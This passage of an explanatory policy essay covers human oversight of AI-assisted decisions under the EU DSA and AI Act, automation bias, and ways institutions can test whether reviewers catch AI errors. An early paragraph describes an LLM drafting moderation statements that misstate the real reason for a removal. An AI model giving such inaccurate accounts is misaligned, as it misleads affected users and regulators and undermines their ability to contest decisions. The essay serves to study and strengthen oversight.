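In the earlier example of a woman who quoted a slur aimed at her, a simple filter could remove the post, and an LLM could then write that the post attacks people for their religion. Article 17 requires the platform to state the facts it relied on, but the filter relied only on the slur. Neither the user nor a regulator could tell from reading the LLM's statement that it does not meet this requirement.

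An LLM can also misstate the reason for a human decision. A moderator may remove a post as a threat, and an LLM drafting the statement to the user may describe it as harassment. The user then appeals against the harassment finding and never learns about the alleged threat. To prevent this, platforms could record the moderator's reason before an LLM drafts the statement. Regulators could then compare a sample of statements with the records of what the software and the moderator did.

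The rule on complaints also depends on how people supervise the AI. A person who approves 2,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, while the Snapchat moderators took an average of 18 seconds just to judge a post. Article 20 sets no minimum time and does not specify whether the supervisor should form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

The EU can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their global turnover, and it has fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The threat of fines gives platforms a strong reason to produce statements and employ supervisors, but less reason to check whether the supervisors catch mistakes. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that many safeguards for automated moderation are not yet fully in place.

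### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

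The law treats the three professions differently:

- **Courts:** Article 14 covers AI intended to help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. It doesn't cover purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments.
- **Medicine:** It covers AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, which includes most software that EU device law treats as informing diagnosis or treatment. It also covers AI that prioritises emergency patients.
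- **Content moderation:** The list of high-risk uses does not include it, so moderators have to look to the DSA instead.

This coverage has gaps. A provider can seek an exemption for a listed use if the AI performs only a narrow or preparatory task that doesn't materially influence the decision. The provider of a tool that summarises case files might claim this exemption, although omitting one document from a summary can change a ruling. Coverage also depends on the system's intended purpose, so a doctor who privately pastes a case into a general chatbot may be using a system that wasn't designed to meet Article 14.

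None of these duties applies yet. The EU planned to apply them to courts from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027, but in 2026 it postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 is based on the assumption that awareness of automation bias helps people resist it. In the trials by Qazi and colleagues, trained doctors still adopted planted errors, but a later group did better with a warning attached to each recommendation. The law could accommodate such warnings because it regulates design as well as training, but it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. The law is stricter about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the second person is not required to work without seeing the first one's answer.

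### What institutions can measure

Hospitals, courts and platforms can test their own oversight without waiting for the law. The available measures detect different failures.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review of a sample | Wrong decisions with convincing reasons | Rare errors, and mistakes that both reviewers make |
| Planted test cases | How often reviewers catch known errors | Errors unlike the planted ones |
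| Logs of accepted and rejected advice | Reviewers who accept nearly everything or decide very quickly | Whether the advice was right |
| Checking cited sources | Invented cases and false quotations | Omitted facts and sources that don't apply |
| Workload limits, compared with actual times | Schedules that leave no time for checking | Reviewers who have time but don't use it |

In a blind second review, another professional decides the case without seeing the AI's advice or the first decision. This is the best way to find an error that the first person adopted from a fluent explanation. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and professionals catch 40% of those errors, 3% of all decisions contain an adopted error, or about 15 in a sample of 500. But if competent professionals ordinarily disagree on 10% of cases, the review would also turn up about 50 ordinary disagreements, and someone would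 have to separate them from the adopted errors.

Planted cases measure the recovery rate directly. If staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true rate is probably between 46% and 72%. That is precise enough to show whether the checking works at all, but not to rank individual employees. A platform can put a test post in the queue without affecting any user. A hospital should use old cases or make sure a planted error can't reach a patient's treatment. A court can't put false advice into a live case, so it would have to test judges on closed files.

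Logs of how often professionals accept AI advice are cheaper but easy to misread. If two doctors each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each reject 50, both have a 95% acceptance rate. But one may have rejected exactly the wrong ones and made no mistakes, while the other may have rejected 50 correct ones, accepted all the errors, and been wrong 100 times. Logs become much more useful when the institution adds the results of blind reviews or later outcomes, such as biopsy results. Judges may reasonably object to administrators tracking how they reach decisions, so a court might collect only totals or let judges run the system themselves.

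Software can check most citations automatically, which leaves people more time to decide whether a genuine source supports the conclusion.

Workload limits make the other duties realistic. If checking a recommendation against the record takes four minutes and the schedule allows two, doctors cannot perform the review that the hospital's policy requires. The limit has to cover all of a doctor's work, because if a hospital allows more time per recommendation without reducing the number of patients, doctors will have less time for everything else.

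### Does the reviewer only absorb the blame?

Critics object that human oversight can protect institutions more than patients, litigants or users. For example, a hospital might buy a tool to save time, set a schedule that doctors can meet only by accepting most of the tool's advice, and then blame a doctor who misses an error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

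Much of the evidence supports this objection. People find it very hard to keep checking a tool that is nearly always right, and a rule that makes them personally responsible doesn't give them more time or better information. A reviewer may also make the public too confident. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, even minimal human review made an AI-assisted decision seem as fair as a human one.

Reviewers do catch some errors that would otherwise stand, as CORA's users did in about a third of the decisions where its advice was wrong. Making a person responsible for the decision also gives patients and litigants someone who can hear their objection and change the outcome. And a professional who expects to answer for a mistake may check more carefully, though the experiments have not tested this.

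I find the reply convincing only where the reviewer has enough time, can see the evidence, and can reject the advice without being punished for the delay. Otherwise, responsibility should move to whoever set the conditions. A doctor should answer for ignoring an obvious contradiction in the record, but the hospital should answer for errors that its schedule left the doctor no time to find. If reviewers catch almost none of the errors planted to test them, the institution should either change their work or acknowledge that the software is making the decisions and take responsibility for them.
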